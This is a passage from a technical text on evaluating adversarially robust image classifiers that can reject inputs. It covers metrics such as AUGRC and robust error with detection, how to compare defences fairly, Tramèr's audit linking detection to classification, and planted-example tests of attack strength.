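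The example is less clear than it looks. IKL-AT had the better AUGRC with two of the four kinds of augmentation and the worse one with the other two. Separating clean from attacked images also changes the picture:

| Average over the four kinds of augmentation | Standard adversarial training | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|
| AUGRC on clean images | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| AUGRC under AutoAttack | 12.53 | 11.83 |
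| Mean of clean and AutoAttack | 7.85 | 8.00 |
| Mean of clean and a 20-step gradient attack | 9.31 | 8.91 |

IKL-AT's disadvantage comes entirely from clean images. It had the better AUGRC under AutoAttack, and it has the better average when the 20-step attack replaces AutoAttack. Another problem with averaging the clean and attacked areas is that each area uses its own ranking and therefore its own thresholds, whereas a deployed classifier applies one threshold to every image.

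The choice of attack matters so much because AutoAttack is designed only to change labels. With the simplest augmentation, the AUROC of standard adversarial training rose from 86.8% on clean images to 97.5% under AutoAttack. This is probably because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when it fails to change the label. Right answers then keep their usual certainty, while wrong ones tend to be less certain, so the two are easy to tell apart. The 20-step attack alters every image. It changed fewer labels than AutoAttack, leaving an accuracy of 54.7% instead of 51.6%, but it did more damage to the ranking, with an AUROC of 77.7% and an AUGRC of 15.81 instead of 12.32.

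AutoAttack tested the ranking very little, as the formula for AUGRC shows. Of the 12.32, about 11.7 comes from the accuracy alone and only 0.6 from errors ranked as more confident than correct predictions. Sournac and colleagues' own method mislabelled fewer images in this test, so its AUGRC was lower (10.70) even though its AUROC was slightly worse (97.0%).

Coverage at fixed risk gives a more practical result. Sournac and colleagues found that, with one kind of augmentation, three of the strongest existing methods could accept 26%, 23% and 18% of images under AutoAttack while keeping the error on accepted images to 5%. IKL-AT, which accepted 23%, labelled 55.4% of the attacked images correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could have accepted about 58% of them (55.4/0.95). Its AUROC was 90.6%, which shows how poorly AUROC predicts coverage at a useful error rate.

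Even these low shares are probably too favourable. Sournac and colleagues' supplement lists three attacks for evaluation: AutoAttack and gradient attacks of 20 and 100 steps. None of them targets the uncertainty score. Their training method uses perturbations designed to distort the network's uncertainty estimate, but their tests do not. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how many wrong answers an attacker could push past a threshold set on clean images, or how many right answers the attacker could get rejected. Searching for *w* and *l* on the same networks would measure both, and could change the ranking of the methods.

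## Comparing defences on equal terms

Papers that propose a defence usually compare it with several older ones, and the winner often depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. A different attack, score or threshold can change which defence performs best.

### The procedure

To compare defences fairly, an evaluator should:

1. Choose the distance, the budget, the score and any rejection cost before seeing results.
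2. Set every threshold on the same held-out clean images, with the same permitted rejection rate, and then measure the actual rate on fresh images.
3. Include as a baseline an ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold.
4. Attack each defence with objectives designed for it, and apply the same stopping rule to all of them.
5. Attack the same test images every time, and record the result for each image.
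6. Report an interval for each difference between defences, as well as for each error rate.

The defences should also share a network design and training data where possible. Otherwise, a defence may rank first only because its network is larger.

### Letting the baseline reject too

Comparing a new rejection rule with a classifier that always answers can exaggerate the rule's contribution, because a plain confidence threshold might have given some of the same benefit. Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training with no rejection, with a confidence threshold, and with their own consistency check, which rejects an image if a small change alters its label. The table gives the robust error with detection:

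| Dataset and budget | No rejection | Confidence threshold | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15.3% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 54.9% | 53.9% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 43.3% |

On MNIST, the check beats the network without rejection by 11.4 points but beats the thresholded network by only 4.5. On SVHN, the threshold hardly helps, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the check.

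Defences given the same limit on clean rejections can still reject clean images at different rates in the test. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues aimed to reject 5% of correctly labelled clean images. Their rejection rates and accuracies imply that the confidence threshold rejected about 7.1% of the images that the adversarially trained network labels correctly, while the consistency check rejected about 5.1%. This puts the confidence threshold at a disadvantage, because robust error with detection counts every clean rejection as a failure. Loosening the threshold to match the check's rejection rate would restore the right answer on about 1.7% of all clean images, so its error could fall by at most about that much. The check would keep about 5 points of its 6.7-point lead.

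### Matching the attack to the defence

Equal effort does not mean running the same attack on everything. Stutz and colleagues attacked adversarial training and their own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, with several versions of an attack that raises confidence in a wrong label. Some versions used step control, which keeps only the steps that improve the objective. The table gives the conditional robust error on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03:

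| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, no step control | 60.9% | 7.2% |
| 200 steps, with step control | 60.8% | 16.2% |
| 1,000 steps, with step control | 60.8% | 40.2% |
| 2,000 steps, with step control | 60.8% | 41.3% |
| Worst case for each image over seven attacks | 62.7% | 68.4% |

Confidence-calibrated training leads adversarial training by more than 50 points under the first attack alone, but trails it by 5.7 points under the full set of attacks. The result for adversarial training barely changes, so checking that an attack has converged on the baseline does not show whether it has converged on the new defence.

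Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted images and found a similar pattern with their own networks. Under a 100-step gradient attack, confidence-calibrated training scored 51.68% and TRADES, another form of adversarial training, scored 57.62%. An attack that targeted several wrong labels separately lowered these scores to 34.21% and 53.69%, widening the gap from about 6 percentage points to more than 19.

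Chen and colleagues built separate attacks for each defence and used more of them against their own, a consistency check. They tried three ways of forcing the check to reject an image and three ways of getting a wrong answer past it. They tried only one way of forcing confidence thresholds to reject an image and two ways of getting a wrong answer past them. The extra attacks make their method's lead more credible, although a better attack on the check could still exist.

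The figures for each defence must also come from the same attack. With Pang and colleagues' rejection score, accuracy on accepted images was 84.32% under AutoAttack but 58.21% under the 100-step gradient attack. AutoAttack's figure is higher because it returns the clean image when it fails, which makes wrong answers easier to reject. Comparing one defence's AutoAttack figure with another's gradient-attack figure could therefore produce a gap of 26 points between equally robust defences.

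### Rankings by threat model

Stutz and colleagues trained their method only on changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, then tested it against attacks not used in training. The table gives conditional robust errors on CIFAR-10, with 1% of correctly labelled clean images rejected. The last column is for a network that other researchers trained against three kinds of distance at once.

| What the attacker may change | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated | TRADES | Three distances |
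|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value by 0.03 (seen in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 43.5% | 53.2% |
| Each value by 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 81.0% | 89.4% |
| The image by a Euclidean distance of 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| All values by a total of 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Any ten values, by any amount | 74.4% | 23.0% | 36.9% | 39.2% |
| A three-pixel border, by any amount | 78.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

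Confidence-calibrated training ranks last against the attack used in training but first against four of the five others. These results support Stutz and colleagues' claim that rejecting low-confidence images helps against attacks not used in training, where ordinary adversarial training does badly.

The Euclidean figure of 52.2% is too low. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.03 moves it a Euclidean distance of only 1.66. The Euclidean attacker, with a budget of 2, can therefore make every change that the first attacker can, and the first attacker achieved an error of 68.4%. The two scores can have slightly different denominators, but even allowing for this, the true Euclidean error must be at least about 65%. Confidence-calibrated training still beats adversarial training under the Euclidean attack, but by at most about 35 points instead of 46.

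A real attacker also isn't limited to one row of the table. When Stutz and colleagues scored each image by its worst result across all the unseen attacks, their method's error was 94.8%, compared with 94.1% for the network trained on three distances and 99.2% for adversarial training. Without the changes of 0.06, the errors were 77.6%, 93.5% and 99.2%, in the same order.

The comparison with TRADES is also uneven because its network has about 46.1 million weights, while the confidence-calibrated one has 4.3 million. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the larger size may explain part of TRADES's lead under the seen attack. When Pang and colleagues tested TRADES and ordinary adversarial training on the same network design, TRADES was only 0.3 points ahead at a budget of 8/255.

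### Rankings by scoring rule

Chen and colleagues' ranking on MNIST depends on the cost of rejection, as noted earlier. The table gives the total robust loss at a budget of 0.3, first with a cost only for rejecting clean images and then with a cost of (1 − r/ε)², which falls gradually as the perturbation r grows:

| Network and rejection rule | Only clean rejections cost | Cost falls gradually |
|---|---|---|
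| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| TRADES, consistency check | 4.2% | 13.0% |

Under the first scoring rule, the consistency check on adversarial training beats the confidence threshold on TRADES, with 3.9% against 6.0% (lower is better). Under the second, it loses, with 13.3% against 7.5%. The ranking also reverses when both defences use the same training method, so the reversal comes from how they reject inputs. The check tends to reject heavily altered digits, which these networks can often still label correctly. With the penalty (1 − r/ε)³, the check still loses, with 8.0% against 6.8%, but with a fourth power it wins, with 5.9% against 6.5%. Few operators could say which of those two penalties suits their application, so the MNIST results don't establish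 a general winner.

On CIFAR-10, the check still beats the confidence threshold under both costs, but not if every rejection counts as a failure. In that case, the check on an adversarially trained network has a standard robust error of at least 55.6%, compared with 52.4% for the same kind of network without rejection.

When two defences are close, even a smaller change of metric can reverse their ranking. In Stutz and colleagues' test with input perturbations of 0.06, adversarial training had a lower false positive rate (here the share of attacks accepted) than confidence-calibrated training, 78.6% against 83.9%. But confidence-calibrated training had the lower conditional robust error, 92.4% against 93.7%.

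### Seven defences on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison follows most of the procedure. It covers seven defences, all designed for a budget of 8/255, and tests them at that budget and at twice that budget:

| Defence | Clean images rejected | 8/255, only clean rejections cost | 8/255, cost falls gradually | 16/255, only clean rejections cost | 16/255, cost falls gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
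| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 72.3% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 99.8% |
| Extra class for rejection | 2.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Pang and colleagues' rejection score | 12.1% | 51.2% | 51.8% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 9.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
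| TRADES, consistency check | 9.6% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 78.1% | 78.7% |

The consistency check takes the first two places in every column. Gradual costs hardly matter here except for confidence-calibrated training, which rejects many slightly altered images. The network with an extra class is harder to rank because it rejected so few clean images. An evaluator could bring its rejection rate closer to the others' by rejecting an image whenever the probability of the extra class exceeds a threshold, instead of only when that class is the most probable.

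When the attacker's budget is doubled, all seven defences have a loss of at least 78%. Their ranking is still of some interest to researchers, but an operator would not want to rely on any of them against such an attacker.

The check also takes longer to run than a confidence threshold, because it needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for each image, and the threshold needs none. A comparison should report this extra computation, since a developer might prefer to use it on a larger network.

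### Comparing certainty scores

Pang and colleagues compared ways of deciding what to reject, using one network design with adversarial training. Their own score, rectified confidence, multiplies the network's confidence by a number between 0 and 1 from a small second network. They train the product to match the probability that the main network gives to the true label. The table gives accuracy on accepted images with at most 5% of correctly labelled images rejected:

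| Rejection score | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Euclidean, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 82.59% | 53.12% | 31.97% | 64.60% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 84.02% | 54.92% | 32.75% | 66.07% |
| Gaussian model, shared covariance | 82.35% | 52.67% | 31.89% | 64.13% |
| Gaussian model, one covariance per class | 84.51% | 53.88% | 31.94% | 65.71% |
| Gaussian mixture | 85.44% | 54.35% | 31.96% | 66.54% |
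| SelectiveNet | 84.19% | 56.41% | 35.25% | 67.49% |
| Energy-based | 85.34% | 57.04% | 34.96% | 67.82% |
| Confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% | 69.10% |
| Rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% | 70.24% |

The first five scores measure how typical an image's internal signals are, and plain confidence beats all five in every column. Without that baseline, local intrinsic dimensionality would have looked like a fairly good choice.

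Rectified confidence improved on plain confidence by 0.4 to 1.1 points. It also did better with TRADES and with confidence-calibrated training in all four tests, so the advantage is probably real. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which used attacks aimed at the rejection rule, rectified confidence was 1.2 points worse than adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The two papers use different scores, and neither difference is large.

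The attacks in the table tried only to change the label. Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would both fool the network and raise the rejection score above its median on the training images. The energy-based score required changes 23% larger than SelectiveNet did when measured by the largest change to any value, but 10% smaller when measured by Euclidean distance. Rectified confidence required the largest changes by both measures.

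### Sampling error with 1,000 attacked images

Attacks are slow, so Stutz et al. and Chen et al. attacked only the first 1,000 test images. The formula for the sampling error of a clean rejection rate also applies to error rates under attack. For an error rate of 50% on 1,000 images, it gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points. For an error rate of 4%, the interval is about ±1.2 points.

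Two defences tested on the same images tend to fail on many of the same ones, which makes their difference more precise than two separate intervals suggest. If, out of n images, b defeat only the first defence and c defeat only the second, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Only images on which the defences disagree add to the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' tables give each defence's total but not b and c, so a reader can only work out a range. The table gives 95% intervals for three differences in robust error with detection:

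| Comparison | Difference | Failures overlap as much as possible | Failures are independent | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training: threshold 50.0%, check 43.3% | 6.7 | ±1.5 | ±4.4 | ±6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, check: adversarial training 43.3%, TRADES 42.9% | 0.4 | ±0.4 | ±4.3 | ±5.8 |
| MNIST: TRADES with threshold 6.0%, adversarial training with check 3.9% | 2.1 | ±0.9 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |

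The true interval probably lies between the first two cases, because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for another. Even in the worst case, the first difference is clear and the third is only just clear. The second difference is four images, which is too few to rank the two defences.

If two defences differ on 20% of images, an interval of ±2 points requires about 1,900 images, and narrowing it to ±1 point requires about 7,700. For losses that can fall between 0 and 1, the evaluator can use the standard deviation of the per-image differences in loss.

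These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so their results don't show how much retraining would change the errors. Stutz and colleagues' tests on SVHN suggest that the change could be several percentage points. As they raised one training setting from 6 to 8 to 10, the conditional robust error rose from 32.8% to 42.3%, then fell to 38.5%. There is no obvious reason for the setting to have such an uneven effect, so chance in training or in the attack probably played a part. Training each defence several times and reporting the spread would help to separate these two sources of variation.

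### What to report

Every result should come with the distance and budget, the number of test images, the threshold, the target and measured clean rejection rates, and the objective, steps and restarts of each attack. The simplest way to supply the rest is a file with one row for each test image. Otherwise, a reader who wants a score that the researchers didn't choose needs the following, with the clean image counted as one of the versions available to the attacker:

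| To calculate | The reader needs |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and coverage | Four counts of clean images: right or wrong, accepted or rejected |
| Standard robust error | The number of images with any rejected version or accepted error |
| Robust error with detection | The number of images that the classifier rejects when clean or that have an accepted error, counting each image once |
| Accepted-error rate under attack | The number of images with an accepted error |
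| Conditional robust error | The number of images with an accepted error, and the number with any accepted version |
| Loss with a constant rejection cost | The number of images with an accepted error, and the number with a rejected version but no accepted error |
| Total robust loss for any falling cost | For each image, whether it has an accepted error and the size of the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects |
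| The first three error rates at another threshold | For each image, the certainty score of the clean version, the highest score of any mislabelled version and the lowest score of any version |
| An interval for the difference between two defences | The number of images on which only the first fails, and the number on which only the second fails |

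## Checking whether a reported robustness figure is plausible

A reader who doubts a published figure rarely has time to build a new attack. Several checks take much less work, and some need only the numbers in the paper.

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 for a classifier that always answers. The second is 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 for a classifier that can reject inputs. In 2022 an expert would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at that budget. The second is harder to judge, since many researchers consider detecting an attack easier than resisting it. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

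### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let f be a classifier with a reject option, and let d be the distance that defines the budget ε. Tramèr builds from it a classifier g that always answers. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, g works as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return its label.
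3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose f is robust with detection on a clean image x with true label y. Then f labels x correctly, and it gives every image within ε of x either the label y or a rejection. Now let an attacker alter x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If f accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

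d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so f must label x′ as y too. Whatever the attacker does within ε/2, g returns the right label. The robust error of g at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the robust error with detection of f at ε. Its clean error is no higher either, since g copies f whenever f answers.

The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

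Tramèr also proves the reverse. If a classifier is robust at ε/2, then rejecting every input within ε/2 of one that it labels differently makes it robust with detection at ε. The proof uses a point halfway between the clean image and the altered one, and such a point always exists for the two usual distances. The resulting detector rejects many clean images, because it answers only where the original classifier's label is stable.

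### Auditing a claim

To apply the result to a published detector, a reader needs the detector's robust accuracy with detection at some perturbation budget. If the detector's paper doesn't report this, the reader can get a lower bound by adding up the rates of rejected clean inputs, missed attacks and clean errors, as Tramèr does, and subtracting the total from 100%.

The reader then halves the budget and looks up the best known classifier for the same dataset and distance. If the detector's figure is much higher, the paper has implicitly claimed a breakthrough in ordinary robust classification. Halving the budget tends to understate this claim, which favours the detector.

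Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at a Euclidean budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that budget.

At a budget of 4.0, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to 44%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at half the budget, 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget. Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks, so this check can raise doubts even about a paper that followed the usual advice.

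If a paper reports only the accepted-error rate under attack, the reader can add the share of clean inputs rejected to that rate and then audit it in the same way. If a paper counts every refusal as a failure, the reader should not halve the budget, because replacing refusals with guesses gives an ordinary classifier that is at least as robust at the same budget.

### Fourteen defences, in 2022 and now

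Tramèr audited 14 defences and found that 12 of them implied a more robust classifier than any then known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but their margins over it ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points.

Ordinary classifiers have improved since then, so some of these verdicts may be out of date. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists the best models for a few fixed budgets, which rarely match the halved ones. The lists still give limits, because a model's accuracy under attack can't rise as the budget grows. For example, the best listed CIFAR-10 model reaches 84.97% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so no listed model can exceed 84.97% at a budget of 0.85.

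The table covers the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet claims and lists each defence under its designers' names. "Largest change" means the largest change to any pixel value.

| Defence | Claimed budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 | Best listed classifier at half the budget, now | Does the claim still exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
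| Yin and colleagues | Euclidean, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | At most 85.0% | Yes |
| Feinman and colleagues | Euclidean, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | At most 85.0% | Unclear |
| Miller and colleagues | Euclidean, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | At most 85.0% | Almost certainly |
| Raghuram and colleagues | Euclidean, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | At most 85.0% | Probably |
| Ma and Liu | Largest change, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | At most 95.2% | Yes |
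| Roth and colleagues | Largest change, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | At least 73.7% | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Largest change, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | At most 73.7% | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Largest change, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | At most 73.7% | Yes |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Xu and colleagues | Euclidean, 1.0 | 67% | 54% | No Euclidean list | Unclear |
| Ma and Liu | Largest change, 2/255 | 68% | 55% | At least 59.7% | Probably not |
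| Jha and colleagues | Largest change, 2/255 | 30% | 55% | At least 59.7% | No |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Largest change, 10/255 | 76% | 30% | At most 59.7% | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Largest change, 26/255 | 7% | 5% | At most 59.7% | Probably not |

Five of the 12 defences still have a claimed figure higher than any on the lists. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 claim is the most striking, because 96% under attack is higher than the clean-image accuracy of any model listed for that distance.

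Miller and colleagues' claim almost certainly remains implausible too. Accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 has risen by less than 5 points, from 80.42% for the 2021 classifier that Tramèr used as a baseline to 84.97% for the current best. Accuracy at a budget of 1.45 would have to rise by 45 points to match the claim.

The 10% baseline was too low, which weakens the case against Raghuram and colleagues' claim of 56%. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) tested a classifier that labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. The method certified correct labels at a distance of 2.0 for 16.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a network that other researchers had published in 2019. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) later reported 2.31 times the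 certified accuracy of the next best method at 2.25, so the gap between certified results and the 56% claim has probably narrowed further. The claim still looks too high, but anyone checking a robustness figure for a large Euclidean budget should look up certified results as well as leaderboards.

The verdicts on two ImageNet claims have probably reversed. The best listed model labels 78.62% of clean images correctly and 59.68% under perturbations of up to 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 would be below Ma and Liu's 68% only if more than half of that drop occurred in the first quarter of the perturbation budget. Yu and colleagues' claim was only 2 points above the 2022 baseline, and ImageNet classifiers have improved a lot since then.

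RobustBench has no MNIST list. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' claim was only 4 points above the best classifier (98% against 94%), while a detector by Ma and colleagues was 27 points above (99% against 72%).

These comparisons depend on the baseline's figure being right. Carlini and colleagues advise using a defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, even if the original paper reported a higher figure. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse models 75.28% and 87.28% on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists them at 73.10% and 84.33%. This is probably because Bunzel used results from AutoAttack alone, while Croce and colleagues also accept results from stronger attacks. By RobustBench's figures, the record at 8/255 is 73.71%, and MeanSparse did not break it. The verdicts in the table are the same with either set of figures. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so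 there may be a more robust classifier that nobody has submitted.

### What an implausible result proves

A claim that fails the audit may still be true. Either the detector's designers have found a much better way to build robust classifiers without noticing, or their figure is wrong. Tramèr recommends that designers who believe their figure announce the breakthrough and expect scrutiny. Most of the audited defences had been tested only against fixed attacks, which makes a wrong figure more likely.

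The main objection is that the classifier g is too slow to run in practice. It must search all images within ε/2 for one that is accepted, and for a neural network no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. A critic could say that a slow classifier might well be more robust than any fast one, so it is not very surprising for a detector to imply that a robust but slow classifier exists.

Tramèr replies that computing power does not seem to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but not on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. Since g uses no more training data than f, it would have to overcome that shortage through computation alone. This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof, because researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification is possible but computationally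 hard. Certified results do match the predicted factor of two, with 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, where the attacker may replace one small square of an image, violate this condition if the change is measured by the size of the square. One patch in the top left corner followed by another in the bottom right produces an image that no single small patch could. The audit doesn't apply to such attacks, or to malware whose author may make any change that leaves the program working.

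Passing the audit is only weak evidence that a figure is correct. Roth and colleagues' claim of 66% was well below the 79% baseline, yet an adaptive attack later defeated their detector completely. Chen and colleagues' consistency check also passes easily, since its best robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 was 57.1%. The credibility of that figure depends on the attacks they ran.

### Comparing the budget with the distance between classes

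Some perturbation budgets ε are so large that no defence could achieve the claimed accuracy. If two clean images with different labels are within ε of each other, an attacker can turn one into the other. A classifier with a reject option has to label both correctly when they are clean, so it can't be robust on both.

Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST, with a Euclidean budget of 8.9. Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, and Tramèr notes that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance. Yet the detector's error rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%. A reader can check such a budget without the detector by measuring the distance from each test image to the nearest differently labelled image in the dataset.

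A classifier that always answers can already be forced into an error at half that distance, because an attacker can move two images of different classes to the same point midway between them. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) may have found this effect in training. On SVHN, many of its counterfactual examples, which are images altered enough to belong to a different class, were at a Euclidean distance of about 1 from the originals, and adversarial training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 or more. The paper offers the link between these two findings as a hypothesis. Its result also suggests that distances between images in a dataset overstate how much robustness is possible, since an attacker may be able to reach another class before reaching any existing image of it.

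### Raising the budget until the attack always succeeds

The attack also needs checking. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting its success rate against the perturbation budget. The curve should never fall, and it should reach 100% at a large enough budget. If it levels off below 100%, the attack is faulty. To draw the curve with less compute, the evaluator can search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

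With a reject option, the budget at which an attack must succeed depends on the score. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so an ordinary classifier can't do better than guessing. But a classifier that can decline may reject the grey image, and robust error with detection doesn't count that rejection as an error. For that score, the evaluator should raise the budget to 1, where the attacker can replace any image with any other. If the classifier accepts at least one image under each of two labels, the attacker can replace every input with an accepted image whose label is wrong for that input, so the true error is 100%.

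Other comparisons can reveal a faulty attack at the normal budget:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that sees only the classifier's outputs.
- Random noise should almost never succeed on an image where the main attack fails. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

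These comparisons can miss an attack that is weak at every budget. For example, an attack that doesn't account for the detector may improve steadily as the budget grows but still fail to find most accepted errors at the budget that matters.

### Planting adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a standard test. They alter the defence so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then check whether the original attack finds it. Unlike the audit, the test requires the defence's code.

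For each clean image, Zimmermann and colleagues generate 999 random images inside the budget and one at its edge, with every pixel value changed by the full amount. They replace only the network's last layer and train the new one to put the clean image and the 999 others in one class and the edge image in a second class. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the edge image is a planted adversarial example. The attack then starts from the clean image and has to find any image within the budget that the new layer puts in the second class. They repeat this for 512 CIFAR-10 images and require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

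Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed it. One attack, on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. The code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time in the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

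The test can be too easy or too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues measure its difficulty by also trying 400 random images for each clean one. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, passing is weak evidence that the attack works. They recommend starting with the hardest version, where the boundary between the two classes lies very close to the planted example, and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that rate, or succeeds only where random guessing does too, it has failed the test.

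### Planted examples for detectors

A classifier with a reject option needs two versions of the test, because the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The detector is the same in both versions.

In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues draw edge images at random until the detector accepts one. The attack must then find an image in the second class that the detector also accepts. Some attacks work by imitating an unaltered image from another class, so the test also supplies accepted images from outside the budget and trains the new layer to put them in the second class.

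An attack that ignores the detector could pass the regular version, because the designers tuned the detector for the original task and it may rarely reject anything in the new one. The inverted version reverses the detector's decisions. The planted example is now one that the original detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image in the second class that the original detector would also reject. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to produce accepted images in one version and rejected images in the other, so it will probably fail at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues count the lower of the two scores.

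Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on three detectors, each set to reject 5% of clean images, and all three attacks failed the test. Two of the detectors, Roth and colleagues' and the honeypot defence, had already been broken. The third was ML-LOO, an image detector by Yang and colleagues (a different group from the Yang and colleagues who designed the speech detector). Its original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that fools the classifier while making the network's internal signals resemble those of an unaltered image. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the detector's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

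An attack can pass the test and still give a false result. In one case, the designers set the attack to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its two-class classifier always labels the clean image correctly. Another attack passed because the test was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

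An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the improved attacks did, including the one that defeated the honeypot detector. Failing the test suggests that a stronger attack may exist, so it is a reason to doubt a high robustness figure but not a successful break.

The standard version of the test requires a network whose last layer is a simple weighted sum. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two other designs, but they expect that adapting it to others, such as classifiers built on generative models, may be difficult or impossible. Designers of such defences would need to develop their own version of the test.
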